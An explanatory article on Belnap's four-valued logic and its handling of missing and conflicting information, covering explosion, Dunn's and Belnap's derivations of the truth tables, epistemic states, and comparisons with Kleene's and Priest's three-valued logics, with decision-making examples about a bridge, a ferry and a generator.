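# Belnap's four-valued logic and its use in models of decision under missing and conflicting information

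## Why a contradiction is a problem for classical logic and for decisions

Belnap's four-valued logic is a system for reasoning from information that may be incomplete, inconsistent or both. The American logician Nuel Belnap set it out in two 1977 papers, building on work by J. Michael Dunn, with a question-answering computer in mind. The logic classifies each sentence by what a reasoner's sources have reported: that it is true (T), that it is false (F), both (B) or nothing (N). Ordinary logic has only the values true and false. Since the 1990s, researchers in decision analysis, which studies how to help people choose among options, have used the same four values to model preferences based on incomplete or conflicting evidence. The argument for the two extra values starts from the problems that arise with only two.

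### Sentences, values and valid inference

In logic, a sentence is an expression that can be true or false, such as "The bridge is open", but not a question such as "Is the bridge open?" A sentence's truth value is its being true or being false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth Values* (2010), Gottlob Frege introduced the notion in 1891 and allowed exactly these two values. Classical logic, the system in nearly every textbook, still has only these two and rests on the principle of bivalence, that every sentence is true or false and no sentence is both.

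Small words build larger sentences out of smaller ones. Negation turns a sentence p into "not p", written ¬p. Conjunction joins two sentences with "and" (p ∧ q), and disjunction joins them with "or" (p ∨ q), where "or" leaves room for both. Classical logic is truth-functional, which means that the value of a compound depends only on the values of its parts, so a table can list every case:

| p | q | ¬p | p ∧ q | p ∨ q |
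|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | true | true |
| true | false | false | false | true |
| false | true | true | false | true |
| false | false | true | false | false |

An inference from premises to a conclusion is valid if the conclusion is true in every case where all the premises are true. For example, "p and q, therefore p" is valid, but "p or q, therefore p" is invalid because its premise is true and its conclusion false when p is false and q is true.

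A logic with more than two values needs a substitute for "true" in the definition of validity. Logicians therefore mark some values as designated, meaning that a sentence with such a value counts as accepted, and call an inference valid if it never leads from designated premises to an undesignated conclusion. The only designated value in classical logic is true. In Belnap's logic, T and B are designated, so a sentence is acceptable once some source has affirmed it, even if another has denied it.

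### From one contradiction to everything

Suppose that a reasoner accepts both p and ¬p, and let q be any other sentence, on any subject.

1. p (first premise)
2. ¬p (second premise)
3. p ∨ q (from line 1)
4. q (from lines 3 and 2)

Line 3 follows by disjunction introduction, because if p is true, then "p or q" is true whatever q may be. Line 4 follows by disjunctive syllogism, which lets us infer the second half of an "or" sentence after ruling out the first. People use this rule all the time. For example, if the keys are in the coat or in the car, and they are not in the coat, then they are in the car. Because q was arbitrary, the same four lines with ¬q in place of q would prove ¬q. A reasoner who accepts one contradiction and follows these rules therefore ends up accepting every sentence.

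Logicians call this result explosion, or *ex contradictione quodlibet* ("from a contradiction, anything"). The truth table also gives a shorter proof. No row makes both p and ¬p true, so no row has true premises and a false conclusion, and the inference is therefore valid.

William of Soissons discovered the four-line argument in the twelfth century, but it is now usually named after the twentieth-century logician C. I. Lewis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996), nobody in antiquity seems to have endorsed explosion, and in the late fifteenth century the Cologne School argued against it by rejecting disjunctive syllogism. Explosion became standard only when Boole, Frege, Russell and others gave logic its mathematical form. Blocking the argument requires giving up one of its two rules or the freedom to chain valid steps together. Belnap's logic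 gives up disjunctive syllogism, as the Cologne logicians did.

A logic in which explosion fails is paraconsistent. One can adopt such a logic simply to work with material that contains a mistake somewhere, without believing, as dialetheists do, that some contradictions are true. Scientists have worked with inconsistent assumptions without using a special logic. In Niels Bohr's model of the atom, an electron circles the nucleus without radiating energy, but Maxwell's equations, which were also part of the theory, require an orbiting electron to radiate. Physicists did not infer arbitrary conclusions about electrons from this contradiction, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their reasoning was arguably paraconsistent. A defender of classical logic could reply that the physicists never used both of the conflicting assumptions in one derivation. A human expert can perhaps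 keep such assumptions apart, but a computer program that applies every rule to every entry cannot, unless someone has specified which entries to separate.

### The bridge and the generator

Suppose a city database holds two entries about the same bridge at the same hour. The police entered "The bridge is open", and the engineers entered "The bridge is closed". Closed means not open, so the entries have the form p and ¬p. A dispatcher now asks whether the hospital's backup generator works, and the database has no information about it.

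If the software draws classical inferences, it can derive that the generator works. The bridge is open, so either the bridge is open or the generator works. The bridge is also not open, so the generator works. If the dispatcher asks instead whether the generator is broken, the software can derive a yes by the same steps.

The program accepted the "or" sentence solely because of the police report. It then used the engineers' report to reject the police report, but wrongly kept the "or" sentence, which no longer had any support.

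A plain lookup table with two conflicting entries would simply return both, but contradictions are generally a problem for systems that draw conclusions from rules using classical logic. Bienvenu, Bourgaux and Kozhemiachenko (2024), in *Queries With Exact Truth Values in Paraconsistent Description Logics*, note that an inconsistent knowledge base entails a positive answer to every yes/no question. In their example, a university's rules state that whoever heads a chair is a full professor, that no full professor is an associate professor, and that no professor is a course. Its data state that Ann is an associate professor and that she heads the chair of artificial intelligence. The rules imply that Ann is a full professor and therefore not an associate professor, which contradicts the data. In classical logic, it then follows that Ann is a course. If the knowledge base uses Belnap's four values,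 it still follows that Ann both is and is not an associate professor, but not that she is a course. The contradiction may have arisen because Ann has just taken over the chair and the university has not finished the paperwork for her promotion.

Even thorough cleaning of the data can leave a contradiction undetected. No two entries about Ann contradict each other directly, and the conflict appears only after someone applies the rules. Typing errors and multiple sources keep introducing new conflicts, and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, no general algorithm detects every logical falsehood.

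Another remedy is to leave the data unchanged and reason from its consistent parts. Computer scientists define a repair as a largest possible part of the data that agrees with the rules, and a cautious system accepts only what follows from every repair. The bridge database has two repairs, one without the police entry and one without the engineers' entry. Nothing about the generator follows from either, so the system no longer gives the absurd answer. Bienvenu and colleagues compare this approach with the four-valued one and prove that each yields some answers that the other does not. The cautious approach has a drawback for decisions, though. Neither "the bridge is open" nor "the bridge is closed" follows from both repairs, so the dispatcher gets the same response as if nobody had reported on the bridge.

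### Hearing nothing and hearing both

Öztürk, Tsoukiàs and Vincke, in *Preference Modelling*, illustrate the difference between missing and conflicting information with the question "Is Anaxagoras intelligent?" Someone who knows Anaxagoras as a Greek philosopher will answer yes. Someone who has found out that Anaxagoras is a dog will answer no. A person who has never heard the name replies "I do not know" because they have too little information. A person who has heard both stories may well give the same reply because they have too much.

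Tsoukiàs, in *A first order, four-valued, weakly paraconsistent logic*, calls the distinction between missing and contradictory information "of capital importance" for decisions, because the decision-maker should try to gather more information in the first case, while someone has to resolve the conflict in the second. If nobody has reported on the bridge, the dispatcher sends a car to look, but if the police and the engineers disagree, it makes more sense to call them both and ask when each was there.

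ClinVar, a public database used in medical genetics, records whether laboratories think a given genetic variant causes disease. When two laboratories disagree, the database shows the variant as conflicting. *Rapid communication of efforts to resolve differences or update variant interpretations* (Rehm, 2018) reports that this flag alerts each laboratory that another may hold different evidence. The laboratories then contact each other and exchange details of cases that they had often been unable to publish for lack of patient consent. A laboratory calls a variant "of uncertain significance" when it judges that the evidence does not support a verdict either way, and the natural response is then to produce more evidence.

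*Strong functional data for pathogenicity or neutrality classify BRCA2 DNA-binding-domain variants* reports laboratory tests of variants in one region of BRCA2, a gene in which harmful variants raise the risk of cancer, and compares the results with existing ClinVar entries. Of 764 variants in that region with suitable entries, 709 were either of uncertain significance or in unresolved conflict. Among 36 variants that the researchers classified as harmful or probably harmful, 14 already had that status in ClinVar without dispute, 11 were listed as uncertain, and 11 were in conflict. New experiments can therefore provide evidence on a dispute as well as fill a gap. The phone call helps only where one person already has evidence that another lacks.

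Confusing missing information with conflicting information, or either with a plain "no", can be dangerous when an opponent is involved. The Graph Model for Conflict Resolution, a method for analysing disputes among several parties, treats each option of each party as either taken or not taken. Kato (2026), in *A Four-Valued Graph Model for Conflict Resolution*, objects that this fails to distinguish "B will not act" from "we do not know whether B will act". A government that assumes B will not act, when it does not know, leaves itself exposed. Kato represents contradictory intelligence about what B is able to do separately, with Belnap's value for "both".

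Sometimes there is no time for either remedy. Tsoukiàs stresses that decision makers usually have a deadline and a limited budget. Some doubt will remain at the deadline, so a model of the decision needs a way to represent it.

### Alternatives, criteria and "at least as good as"

Decision analysts call the options they compare "alternatives" and the points of view from which they compare them "criteria". Suppose the city must either repair its bridge (alternative x) or replace it (alternative y), and the criteria are cost and expected length of service.

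The basic statement in many models of preference is S(x,y), "x is at least as good as y", also called the outranking relation. It has a direction, so each pair of alternatives gives rise to two statements, S(x,y) and S(y,x). In classical logic each of them is true or false, which leaves four combinations:

| S(x,y) | S(y,x) | Relation between x and y |
|---|---|---|
| true | false | strict preference for x: P(x,y) |
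| false | true | strict preference for y: P(y,x) |
| true | true | indifference: I(x,y) |
| false | false | incomparability: R(x,y) |

In symbols, P(x,y) is S(x,y) ∧ ¬S(y,x), I(x,y) is S(x,y) ∧ S(y,x), and R(x,y) is ¬S(x,y) ∧ ¬S(y,x). Indifference means that the two alternatives would do equally well, while incomparability means that the decision-maker cannot rank them, even as equals. Every pair falls into exactly one row, and S alone defines all of these relations.

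The scheme assumes, as Tsoukiàs points out, that the reasons against S(x,y) are the complement of the reasons for it. Where there is no case for "x is at least as good as y", the model treats the statement as false. The bottom row, R(x,y), therefore covers two different situations. In the first, the city has no estimates of cost or service life for either plan. It has no grounds for S(x,y) or for S(y,x), so both come out false and the plans are incomparable. In the second, the city has excellent estimates, which show that repair is far cheaper and replacement would last far longer, and the council finds each difference too large to overlook. There are strong grounds against both statements, so the plans are again incomparable. The city should commission estimates in the first situation, but in the second more estimates would waste money, and the council has to debate how much durability is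 worth.

Outright contradiction is worse. Suppose one adviser argues for S(x,y), another argues for ¬S(x,y), and an analyst enters both in the model as premises. By the four-line derivation above, S and its negation then both hold between any two alternatives. It follows that repair is both strictly better and strictly worse than replacement. If a ferry were added as a third alternative, it would also be both strictly better and strictly worse than each of the other two.

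Three-valued logics add one value to true and false, and their users read it either as a gap (neither true nor false) or as a conflict (both), according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Valued Logic*. Belnap added two values, N for the gap and B for the conflict.

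## The four values and Belnap's question-answering machine, 1962 to 1977

The four values began as a technical device in relevance logic, which requires the premises of a valid argument to have something to do with its conclusion. At first nobody could say what the values meant, and their use for handling conflicting reports came later.

### Tables without a meaning

In the late 1950s Belnap and Alan Ross Anderson were building a relevance logic they called E. Omori and Wansing (2019) recount in *New Essays on Belnap-Dunn Logic* that Belnap's 1959 doctoral dissertation dealt with the simplest statements of E, those of the form "A entails B" in which A and B contain no connectives besides "and", "or" and "not". Logicians call these statements first-degree entailments, and many still call Belnap's four-valued logic FDE.

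Belnap also found an intuitive test for such entailments. His *(Some) papers and publications* lists an abstract about it from 1959 and the full paper with Anderson, "Tautological Entailments", from 1962. To apply the test, one rewrites A as "and" sentences joined by "or", and B as "or" sentences joined by "and", using only atomic sentences (those without connectives) and their negations as building blocks. A entails B if every "and" sentence in A shares a building block with every "or" sentence in B. For example, "p and q" entails "q or r" because both contain q, but "p and not p" does not entail q because they share no building block.

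Disjunctive syllogism also fails the test. Its premises, "p or q" and "not p", can be rewritten as "(not p and p) or (not p and q)". The second half contains the conclusion, q, but the first half does not, so the entailment fails. The rewriting procedure cannot show what sort of situation would make the premises hold without the conclusion, and neither could the truth tables of the time. The first set of tables that picked out the right entailments had eight values. The British logician Timothy Smiley then pointed out that four were enough, but he had no intuitive reading for them.

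J. Michael Dunn, who was Belnap's doctoral student at Pittsburgh, supplied one. His thesis of 1966 explained the failure of explosion in terms of topics: q may be about something that "p and not p" is not about. In a talk in New York in December 1969, which Omori and Wansing printed for the first time fifty years later, he switched to the more familiar vocabulary of truth and falsity. He kept the two classical values but let a sentence have both of them at once. Each connective then needs a condition for truth and a separate condition for falsity:

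- "Not A" is true if A is false, and false if A is true.
- "A and B" is true if both parts are true, and false if at least one part is false.
- "A or B" is true if at least one part is true, and false if both parts are false.

The second half of each line is redundant in classical logic, where whatever is not true is false, but it is needed in Belnap's logic. Disjunctive syllogism fails there when p is both true and false and q is only false, because "p or q" is true and "not p" is true, but q is not true.

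Dunn told his audience that when he taught the four-line derivation of an arbitrary sentence from a contradiction, he used to explain the last step by saying that one of p and q is true and that, given "not p", p is not the true one. Once a student shouted back, "But p was the true one", and told him to look again at his assumption. Dunn decided that the student was right. He did not think any sentence really is both true and false, but people do suppose, assert and believe contradictory things, and he wanted a theory of what would have to hold if those things were true.

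Dunn first used the value "neither" to get rid of an unwanted theorem, not to represent missing information. In most of the 1969 talk, he required every sentence to have at least one of the values true and false. This left him with an entailment that E rejects, from "p and not p" to "q or not q". The premise is always at least false and the conclusion always at least true, so neither way of refuting the entailment works. Dunn solved this by letting q have no value. He published the full semantics in 1976.

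The French philosopher Dominique Dubarle also generalised classical logic to four values in a 1963 manuscript, but it was not published until 1989, by which time Belnap's version was standard.

### A computer with several informants

Belnap presented his ideas at two conferences in 1975, and the papers came out in separate volumes in 1977 (bibliographies sometimes give 1976). "How a Computer Should Think" argues for the logic at length, and "A Useful Four-Valued Logic" works out the technical side. Martins, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Many-logic modal structures and information-based logics* that the formal system and the four-valued tables already existed, and that Belnap's contribution was to say what the values are for. Font (1997), in *Belnap's Four-Valued Logic and De Morgan Lattices*, attributes the logic's popularity to this interpretation.

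Belnap imagines a computer that answers questions by drawing conclusions from what several informants have told it. The informants are generally reliable but not infallible, so sooner or later two of them will contradict each other, perhaps without anybody noticing. In Belnap's example, they disagree about who won baseball's World Series in 1971. The computer should report the disagreement to anyone who asks about baseball, but the disagreement should not affect its answers about airline schedules, as it would if the computer reasoned classically.

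When two reports conflict, Belnap's computer keeps both and leaves the judgment to its users. Belnap granted that a complete reasoner would have some strategy for giving up beliefs that turn out to be inconsistent, but he knew of no practical strategy that a machine could carry out, and he did not want to make one up. Discarding either report also risks losing the correct one, since both informants are usually right. He claimed only that one should use the logic sometimes, in circumstances like these.

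For each atomic sentence the computer keeps two marks, one for "somebody has told me that this is true" and one for "somebody has told me that this is false". Writing 1 for a mark that is present and 0 for one that is absent gives four pairs:

| Value | Pair (told true?, told false?) | What the sources have reported | Answer to "Is it so?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | (1,0) | only that it is true | yes |
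| F | (0,1) | only that it is false | no |
| B | (1,1) | that it is true and that it is false | yes and no |
| N | (0,0) | nothing | don't know |

A set-up, in Belnap's terminology, assigns one of these values to every atomic sentence. Three atomic sentences have 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible set-ups. A new report about an atomic sentence changes a 0 to a 1, or changes nothing if the 1 is already there. It never changes a 1 back to a 0. Panti's *Multi-valued Logics* describes how a computer that is told p and then "not p" moves p from N to T and then to B, and the value can only go up.

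Blasio (2022) points out in *Revisiting the Dunn-Belnap logic* that the values T and F describe the state of the computer's information, not classical truth and falsity. If every informant wrongly reports that the bridge is open, the statement "the bridge is open" has the value T even though the bridge is closed. Whether these values should be called truth values at all came into dispute in 2008.

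The marks also do not record who made a report, how many people made it or when. If the police see traffic on the bridge at nine and the engineers close it at ten, both reports may be correct, but the computer will show B unless the time is part of the sentence. An informant who withdraws a statement produces the same B as two informants who disagree. Ten reports against one produce the same B as one against one.

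Later versions of the machine differ in where conflicts can arise. In *Processing Information from a Set of Sources*, Avron, Ben-Naim and Konikowska let each source label a sentence true, false or unknown, and a separate processor collects the labels. No source can label a sentence both true and false, so a direct conflict requires at least two sources. In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (2025), the source is a large language model. The reasoning program sends the model an atomic sentence and gets back a pair of values, the first for whether the model could verify the sentence and the second for whether it could refute it. Because the model attempts these separately, it can produce B or N on its own.

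### Values for compound sentences

Informants mostly report simple facts, but users ask about combinations. Dunn's clauses carry over directly if one reads "true" as "told true" and "false" as "told false". In pair notation they become three short formulas:

- ¬(a,b) = (b,a)
- (a,b) ∧ (c,d) = (min(a,c), max(b,d))
- (a,b) ∨ (c,d) = (max(a,c), min(b,d))

Negation swaps the two entries, so it exchanges T and F and leaves B and N unchanged. If sources have both affirmed and denied that the bridge is open, they have also both denied and affirmed that it is not open. For "and", the first entry is the minimum of the parts' first entries, because an "and" sentence counts as told true only if both parts do. The second entry is the maximum of their second entries, because denying one part is enough to deny the whole. For "or", the first entry is the maximum and the second is the minimum.

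The full table for "and", with one part down the side and the other along the top, is:

| p ∧ q | q = T | q = B | q = N | q = F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = T | T | B | N | F |
| p = B | B | B | F | F |
| p = N | N | F | N | F |
| p = F | F | F | F | F |

And for "or":

| p ∨ q | q = T | q = B | q = N | q = F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = T | T | T | T | T |
| p = B | T | B | T | B |
| p = N | T | T | N | N |
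| p = F | T | B | N | F |

The corners contain the classical tables. Most of the other entries are what one would expect, but "B and N" is F and "B or N" is T. Nearly everyone who sees the tables for the first time is puzzled that a conflict (B) and a gap (N) can combine into a plain no or a plain yes.

In the dispatcher's database, "The bridge is open" (p) has the value B and "The generator works" (q) has the value N. For "p and q" the formula gives (min(1,0), max(1,0)) = (0,1), which is F. The engineers' denial of p is enough to deny "p and q". Affirming it would also require a report that the generator works, and there is none. For "p or q" the formula gives (max(1,0), min(1,0)) = (1,0), which is T. The police report that the bridge is open is enough to affirm "p or q". Denying it would require denials of both p and q, and nobody has denied q.

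The answer F to "p and q" correctly summarizes the reports, but it doesn't show that one part is in dispute and the other unexamined. The dispatcher therefore has to ask about each part to find out which remedy it needs.

### Two ways of ordering the values

The pairs suggest two ways to compare values, by how favourable each is to the sentence or by how many reports it rests on.

The truth order is the answer to the first question. A value is at least as high as another in this order if its first entry is at least as large and its second entry is at most as large. F is at the bottom, T is at the top, and B and N lie between them. Neither B nor N is higher than the other, because B has more support than N but also more opposition. "And" yields the highest value that is no higher than either part, and "or" yields the lowest value that is no lower than either part. This also shows why "B and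 N" is F, the only value below both, and "B or N" is T, the only value above both. Belnap used this order to define valid inference, in which the conclusion never has a lower value than the premises taken together.

In the information order, a value is at least as high as another if it has at least as much in both entries. N is at the bottom and B at the top, while T and F lie between them and are not comparable, since each contains a report that the other lacks. Both orders form the same diamond, with one rotated a quarter turn from the other. If N is on the left, B on the right, T at the top and F at the bottom, the truth order runs upwards and the information order runs from left to right. Negation reverses the truth order but preserves the information order. The more favourable p is, the less favourable "not p" is, but both rest on the same number of marks.

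*Four imprints of Belnap's useful four-valued logic in computer science* (2025) credits Belnap with first identifying the two orders. A set of values that carries both orders in a suitable way is now called a bilattice, and computer scientists used bilattices to merge sources from 1986 on.

A fact that Font uses in one of his proofs suggests that the logic needs the information order as well as the truth order and the three tables. Swapping N and B throughout the tables leaves them unchanged. "T and B" is B, "T and N" is N, and "B and N" is F either way. As far as "and", "or" and "not" are concerned, having conflicting reports and having no reports are therefore interchangeable. The information order supplies the difference between them, which is the reason for using the logic in decisions. A sentence starts at N, and once it reaches B, further reports can no longer change its value.

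### Scott's argument for the tables

Belnap wanted support for the tables beyond Dunn's clauses, so he also gave an argument that starts from what a computer can do. He took its main idea from the logician Dana Scott.

Around 1970 Scott was developing a mathematical theory of computation. He ordered the possible inputs and outputs of a program by how much information they contain, and said that one item approximates another if the second contains everything in the first and perhaps more. Such an ordering is an approximation lattice if any collection of items has a least common extension and a greatest common part. Scott's thesis was that only the continuous functions on such a lattice matter to computing. For a finite lattice, continuity is equivalent to monotonicity, which means that if the input gains information, the output must not lose any. A program that has printed part of a result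 from partial input should not have to take it back when the rest of the input arrives.

Belnap's information order makes the four values an approximation lattice. N approximates every value, T and F each approximate B, and neither T nor F approximates the other. Belnap then asked which tables for the connectives are monotonic in this order and agree with classical logic on T and F.

Only one extension of classical negation to the four values preserves the approximation order. Classical logic gives ¬T = F and ¬F = T. Since N approximates both T and F, ¬N must approximate both F and T, and only N does. Since T and F both approximate B, F and T must both approximate ¬B, so ¬B can only be B.

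For conjunction, monotonicity requires "T and N" to approximate both "T and T", which is T, and "T and F", which is F, so "T and N" is N. By the reverse argument, "T and B" is B. It follows that "N and N" is N and "B and B" is B. But monotonicity does not settle "F and N", which could be F or N, or "F and B", which could be F or B. A cautious machine could, for example, assign N to an "and" sentence whenever any part is unreported.

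To close the gap, Belnap used a connection between "and" and "or" from classical logic, where "x and y" has the value of x exactly when "x or y" has the value of y. Suppose this also holds for the four values. Monotonicity makes "F or N" equal to N, by the same reasoning that made "T and N" equal to N, so "F and N" is F. Likewise, "F or B" is B, so "F and B" is F.

The entries so far determine the last one, "B and N". N approximates F, so "B and N" must approximate "B and F", which is F. F approximates B, so "F and N", which is also F, must approximate "B and N". Since "B and N" and F approximate each other, they are equal. A mirror-image argument gives the table for "or", in which "B or N" is T.

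Dunn and Belnap arrived at the same tables in different ways. Dunn asked when a compound is true and when it is false, while Belnap asked which functions a computer that accumulates information could compute. Their agreement makes the odd entries harder to dismiss as a quirk of notation. Belnap's approach assumes that information only accumulates, so Scott's condition would be wrong for a program that revised its beliefs and took back earlier conclusions.

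Basu (2026), in *How a computer might think*, reads N as "not known yet", the state of a computation that is still running and may end in any of several values. On that reading, "B and N" should remain open, because the compound would be B if the computation ended in "true" and F if it ended in "false". Basu therefore gives "B and N" the value N, and does the same for "B or N". This choice gives up the diamond and the rule that lets us infer "p or q" from p.

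Basu's table also fails Scott's condition. Suppose somebody has denied p and q is still open, so "p and q" is F. If somebody else affirms p, p becomes B and Basu's table changes "p and q" from F to N. The computer then has to withdraw a correct answer because it has received more information. This does not make Basu's logic incoherent, because Basu's computer stops as soon as a sentence reaches true, false or both, so p never goes from F to B. The disputed entries therefore depend on whether N means that there are no reports yet or that a result is still to come. Belnap's machine needs the first reading because it has to answer from the reports it already has.

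### Three questions for the dispatcher

Suppose that the police have also reported a third fact, r, "The ferry is running". The set-up is then p = B, q = N, r = T, and the dispatcher asks three questions:

| Question | In symbols | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there any way across the river? | p ∨ r | (1,1) ∨ (1,0) = (1,0) | T |
| Are both crossings in service? | p ∧ r | (1,1) ∧ (1,0) = (1,1) | B |
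| Is there a way across, and is the generator out of order? | (p ∨ r) ∧ ¬q | (1,0) ∧ (0,0) = (0,0) | N |

The first answer is the most useful. Nobody has denied that the ferry is running, so an ambulance can set off before anyone settles the dispute about the bridge. The second answer is a reason to call the police and the engineers. The third is a reason to call the hospital, because the dispatcher needs that answer to decide whether to send a mobile generator across.

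This method has worked so far because the reports were about atomic sentences. Now the engineers report that either the ferry or the generator has broken down, without saying which. This message, ¬q ∨ ¬r, is not atomic, so the computer must record it another way.

No single set-up represents exactly what the engineers said. If the machine marks either q or r as told false, it records a claim they did not make, and marking both records two such claims. If it marks neither, the set-up does not change, and ¬q ∨ ¬r keeps the value it had before the message, N ∨ F = N.

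Belnap's solution is to let the computer work with several set-ups at once. He calls such a collection an epistemic state. When a report comes in, the computer finds the smallest additions that would make the reported sentence told true. Here there are two, a "told false" mark for q and a "told false" mark for r. It makes a copy of the current set-up for each of them and adds the mark:

- In the first set-up the generator is the culprit: p = B, q = F, r = T.
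- In the second it is the ferry: p = B, q = N, r = B.

If the state consists of several set-ups, the computer does this for each one, and it can then drop any set-up that has all of another's marks and more. A report about a single atomic sentence, or an "and" sentence made up of such reports, allows only one smallest addition, so it does not increase the number of set-ups.

To answer a question, the computer works out the value in each set-up by the usual tables and keeps only the marks that all the set-ups have in common. For the question whether the ferry is running, the set-ups give T and B, which share only the "told true" mark, so the answer is T. For the generator they give F and N, which have no mark in common, so the answer is N. Both answers are the same as before the engineers' message. But the answer to "Are the ferry and the generator both working?" has changed. Before the message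 it was T ∧ N = N. Now it is F, because the first set-up gives T ∧ F = F and the second gives B ∧ N = F.

Now the police call to say that the generator is working. The computer adds a "told true" mark for q to each set-up:

| | p | q | r | q ∧ r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set-up | B | B | T | B |
| Second set-up | B | T | B | B |
| Answer | B | T | T | B |

A classical reasoner would combine the engineers' message with the new report and conclude that the ferry has broken down, contradicting the earlier police statement that it is running. Belnap's computer does not draw this conclusion. It answers yes about the ferry, yes about the generator, and "yes and no" to the question whether both are working. These answers describe the situation rather well, because the sources do not disagree about the ferry alone or the generator alone. The three statements cannot all be right, but nothing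 in them shows which is wrong.

The last row of the table also shows that an epistemic state is not truth-functional. The table for "and" makes "T and T" equal to T, yet here two sentences with the answer T have a conjunction with the answer B. The tables hold within each set-up, but they can fail when only the marks common to all the set-ups are kept. Belnap's logic is therefore truth-functional only within a single set-up. A decision model that stores one value for each statement and calculates the rest by the tables cannot represent a message like the engineers'.

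The extra precision requires many more set-ups. Ten either-or messages about twenty atomic sentences, none of them mentioned before, produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 set-ups, and twenty such messages about forty sentences produce more than a million.

### Rules and networks

A machine that draws conclusions also needs conditional information, such as "If the bridge is closed, the ferry runs all night". According to *Relevance Logic in Computer Science*, Stuart Shapiro and Mitchell Wand proposed in 1976 that question-answering systems use relevance logic, arguing among other things that an implication should serve as a rule of inference as well as a statement of fact. Belnap, who cited their work, similarly treated a conditional as an instruction to improve the epistemic state.

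He also assumed that there is one computer and that its informants report sentences only as true or false. If one Belnap computer feeds another, the second may receive a report from the first that a sentence is "told both", and a report from a different computer that it is only "told false". To record any combination of the four values, the second computer needs 2⁴ = 16 new ones. If it feeds a further computer, the number grows to 2¹⁶ = 65,536, as Shramko and Wansing calculate in *Supplement to Truth Values*. They also found that at every stage, the valid inferences involving "and", "or" and "not" remain the first-degree entailments that Belnap had isolated in 1959.

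## What follows from conflicting premises: comparison with classical and three-valued logics

A computer that draws conclusions needs rules for valid inference as well as rules for calculating the values of compound sentences. Under Belnap's definition, premises entail a conclusion when, in every set-up, the conclusion's value is at least as high in the truth order as the value of the premises joined by "and". An inference that leads from B to N in some set-up is therefore invalid even though N is not lower than B, because the two values are incomparable.

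Later authors often use the definition by designated values, T and B, instead. The first definition seems stricter. For the conclusion to be at least as high as the premises in the truth order, it must keep any "told true" mark they have together and must not add a "told false" mark, whereas the second definition concerns only the "told true" marks. Font proves that both definitions nevertheless pick out the same inferences. Suppose an inference breaks the rule about "told false" marks in some set-up, so that the premises taken together have the value T or N and the conclusion has F or B. Now exchange N and B for every atomic sentence. The tables stay the same under this exchange, so the premises now have T or B and the conclusion has F or N, and the inference also fails the test for designated values. For the same reason, one could designate T and N instead of T and B without changing the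 logic.

### What fails and what survives

A countermodel is a set-up in which the premises have designated values and the conclusion does not. A single countermodel shows that an inference is invalid.

| Inference | Set-up | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion: p, ¬p, therefore q | p = B, q = F | B, B | F |
| Disjunctive syllogism: p ∨ q, ¬p, therefore q | p = B, q = F | B, B | F |
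| Excluded middle: p ∨ ¬p, from no premises | p = N | none | N |

The first countermodel works for any premises that do not mention q. It assigns B to every atomic sentence in the premises and F to q. Every premise then has the value B, because "and", "or" and "not" applied to B always yield B. So no set of premises, however contradictory, entails an atomic sentence that it does not mention.

The third row also implies that the logic has no tautologies. If every atomic sentence has the value N, so does every compound, so no sentence is designated in all set-ups. If the dispatcher asks whether the hospital's generator either works or does not work, the computer answers "don't know". This answer is correct as a report that nobody has told the computer anything about this generator, though it sounds absurd as a statement about generators.

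Many classical laws do survive. A double negation has the same value as the original sentence, and "and" distributes over "or" in the usual way: p ∧ (q ∨ r) has the same value as (p ∧ q) ∨ (p ∧ r). So do the De Morgan laws, which turn the denial of an "and" sentence into an "or" sentence made up of denials, and vice versa. In pair notation, the first of them takes one line:

¬((a,b) ∧ (c,d)) = (max(b,d), min(a,c)) = (b,a) ∨ (d,c) = ¬(a,b) ∨ ¬(c,d)

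These laws are what allowed Belnap to rewrite sentences for his test of 1959 without changing their values.

Reasoning by cases also remains valid, so if p entails r and q entails r, then "p or q" entails r. Contraposition holds only in a restricted form. If A entails C, then ¬C entails ¬A, because negation reverses the truth order, but one cannot keep a second premise fixed while contraposing. For example, p and q together entail p. Keeping p as a premise and contraposing the rest would give "p and ¬p, therefore ¬q", which is explosion. Font proves that the usual principles for "and" and "or", together with double negation and the restricted form of contraposition, are enough to characterise the logic.

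### Kleene's logic and Priest's

Two well-known three-valued logics result from deleting one value from Belnap's tables. Deleting B gives the strong logic that Stephen Kleene introduced in the 1930s in work on computations that may never produce a result. Its values are T, F and N, and only T is designated. Deleting N gives the Logic of Paradox, which Graham Priest published in 1979 with sentences such as "This sentence is false" in mind. Its values are T, F and B, and both T and B are designated.

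In Kleene's logic, explosion is valid because "p and not p" is always F or N, and so is never designated. Disjunctive syllogism is also valid, because "not p" is T only if p is F, and then "p or q" has the same value as q. Excluded middle fails when p is N, and the logic has no tautologies, for the same reason that Belnap's has none.

In Priest's logic, explosion and disjunctive syllogism fail as they do in Belnap's, but every classical tautology stays designated. For example, "p or not p" is always T or B. If a sentence has the value F in a set-up without gaps, replacing every B in that set-up with T removes "told false" marks from the parts and, by Scott's condition, cannot add marks to the compound. The sentence therefore still has no "told true" mark, and since all values are now classical, it is false and so was not a classical tautology.

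| | Classical | Kleene | Priest | Belnap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values | T, F | T, F, N | T, F, B | T, F, B, N |
| Designated values | T | T | T, B | T, B |
| p, ¬p, therefore q | valid | valid | invalid | invalid |
| p ∨ q, ¬p, therefore q | valid | valid | invalid | invalid |
| p ∨ ¬p | always designated | not always | always designated | not always |
| Tautologies | yes | none | same as classical | none |
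| p ∧ ¬p, therefore q ∨ ¬q | valid | valid | valid | invalid |

Anything valid in Belnap's logic is valid in the other three, because they allow only some of Belnap's set-ups. But some inferences that are valid in both Kleene's and Priest's logics fail in Belnap's, as the last row of the table shows. The inference from "p and not p" to "q or not q" is valid in Kleene's logic because its premise is never designated, and in Priest's because its conclusion always is. In Belnap's logic it fails when p is B and q is N, since the premise is then B and the conclusion N. Dunn let sentences have no value in order to get rid of this entailment. A countermodel needs a conflict about one sentence and a gap about another in the same set-up, which the dispatcher has with the bridge and the generator.

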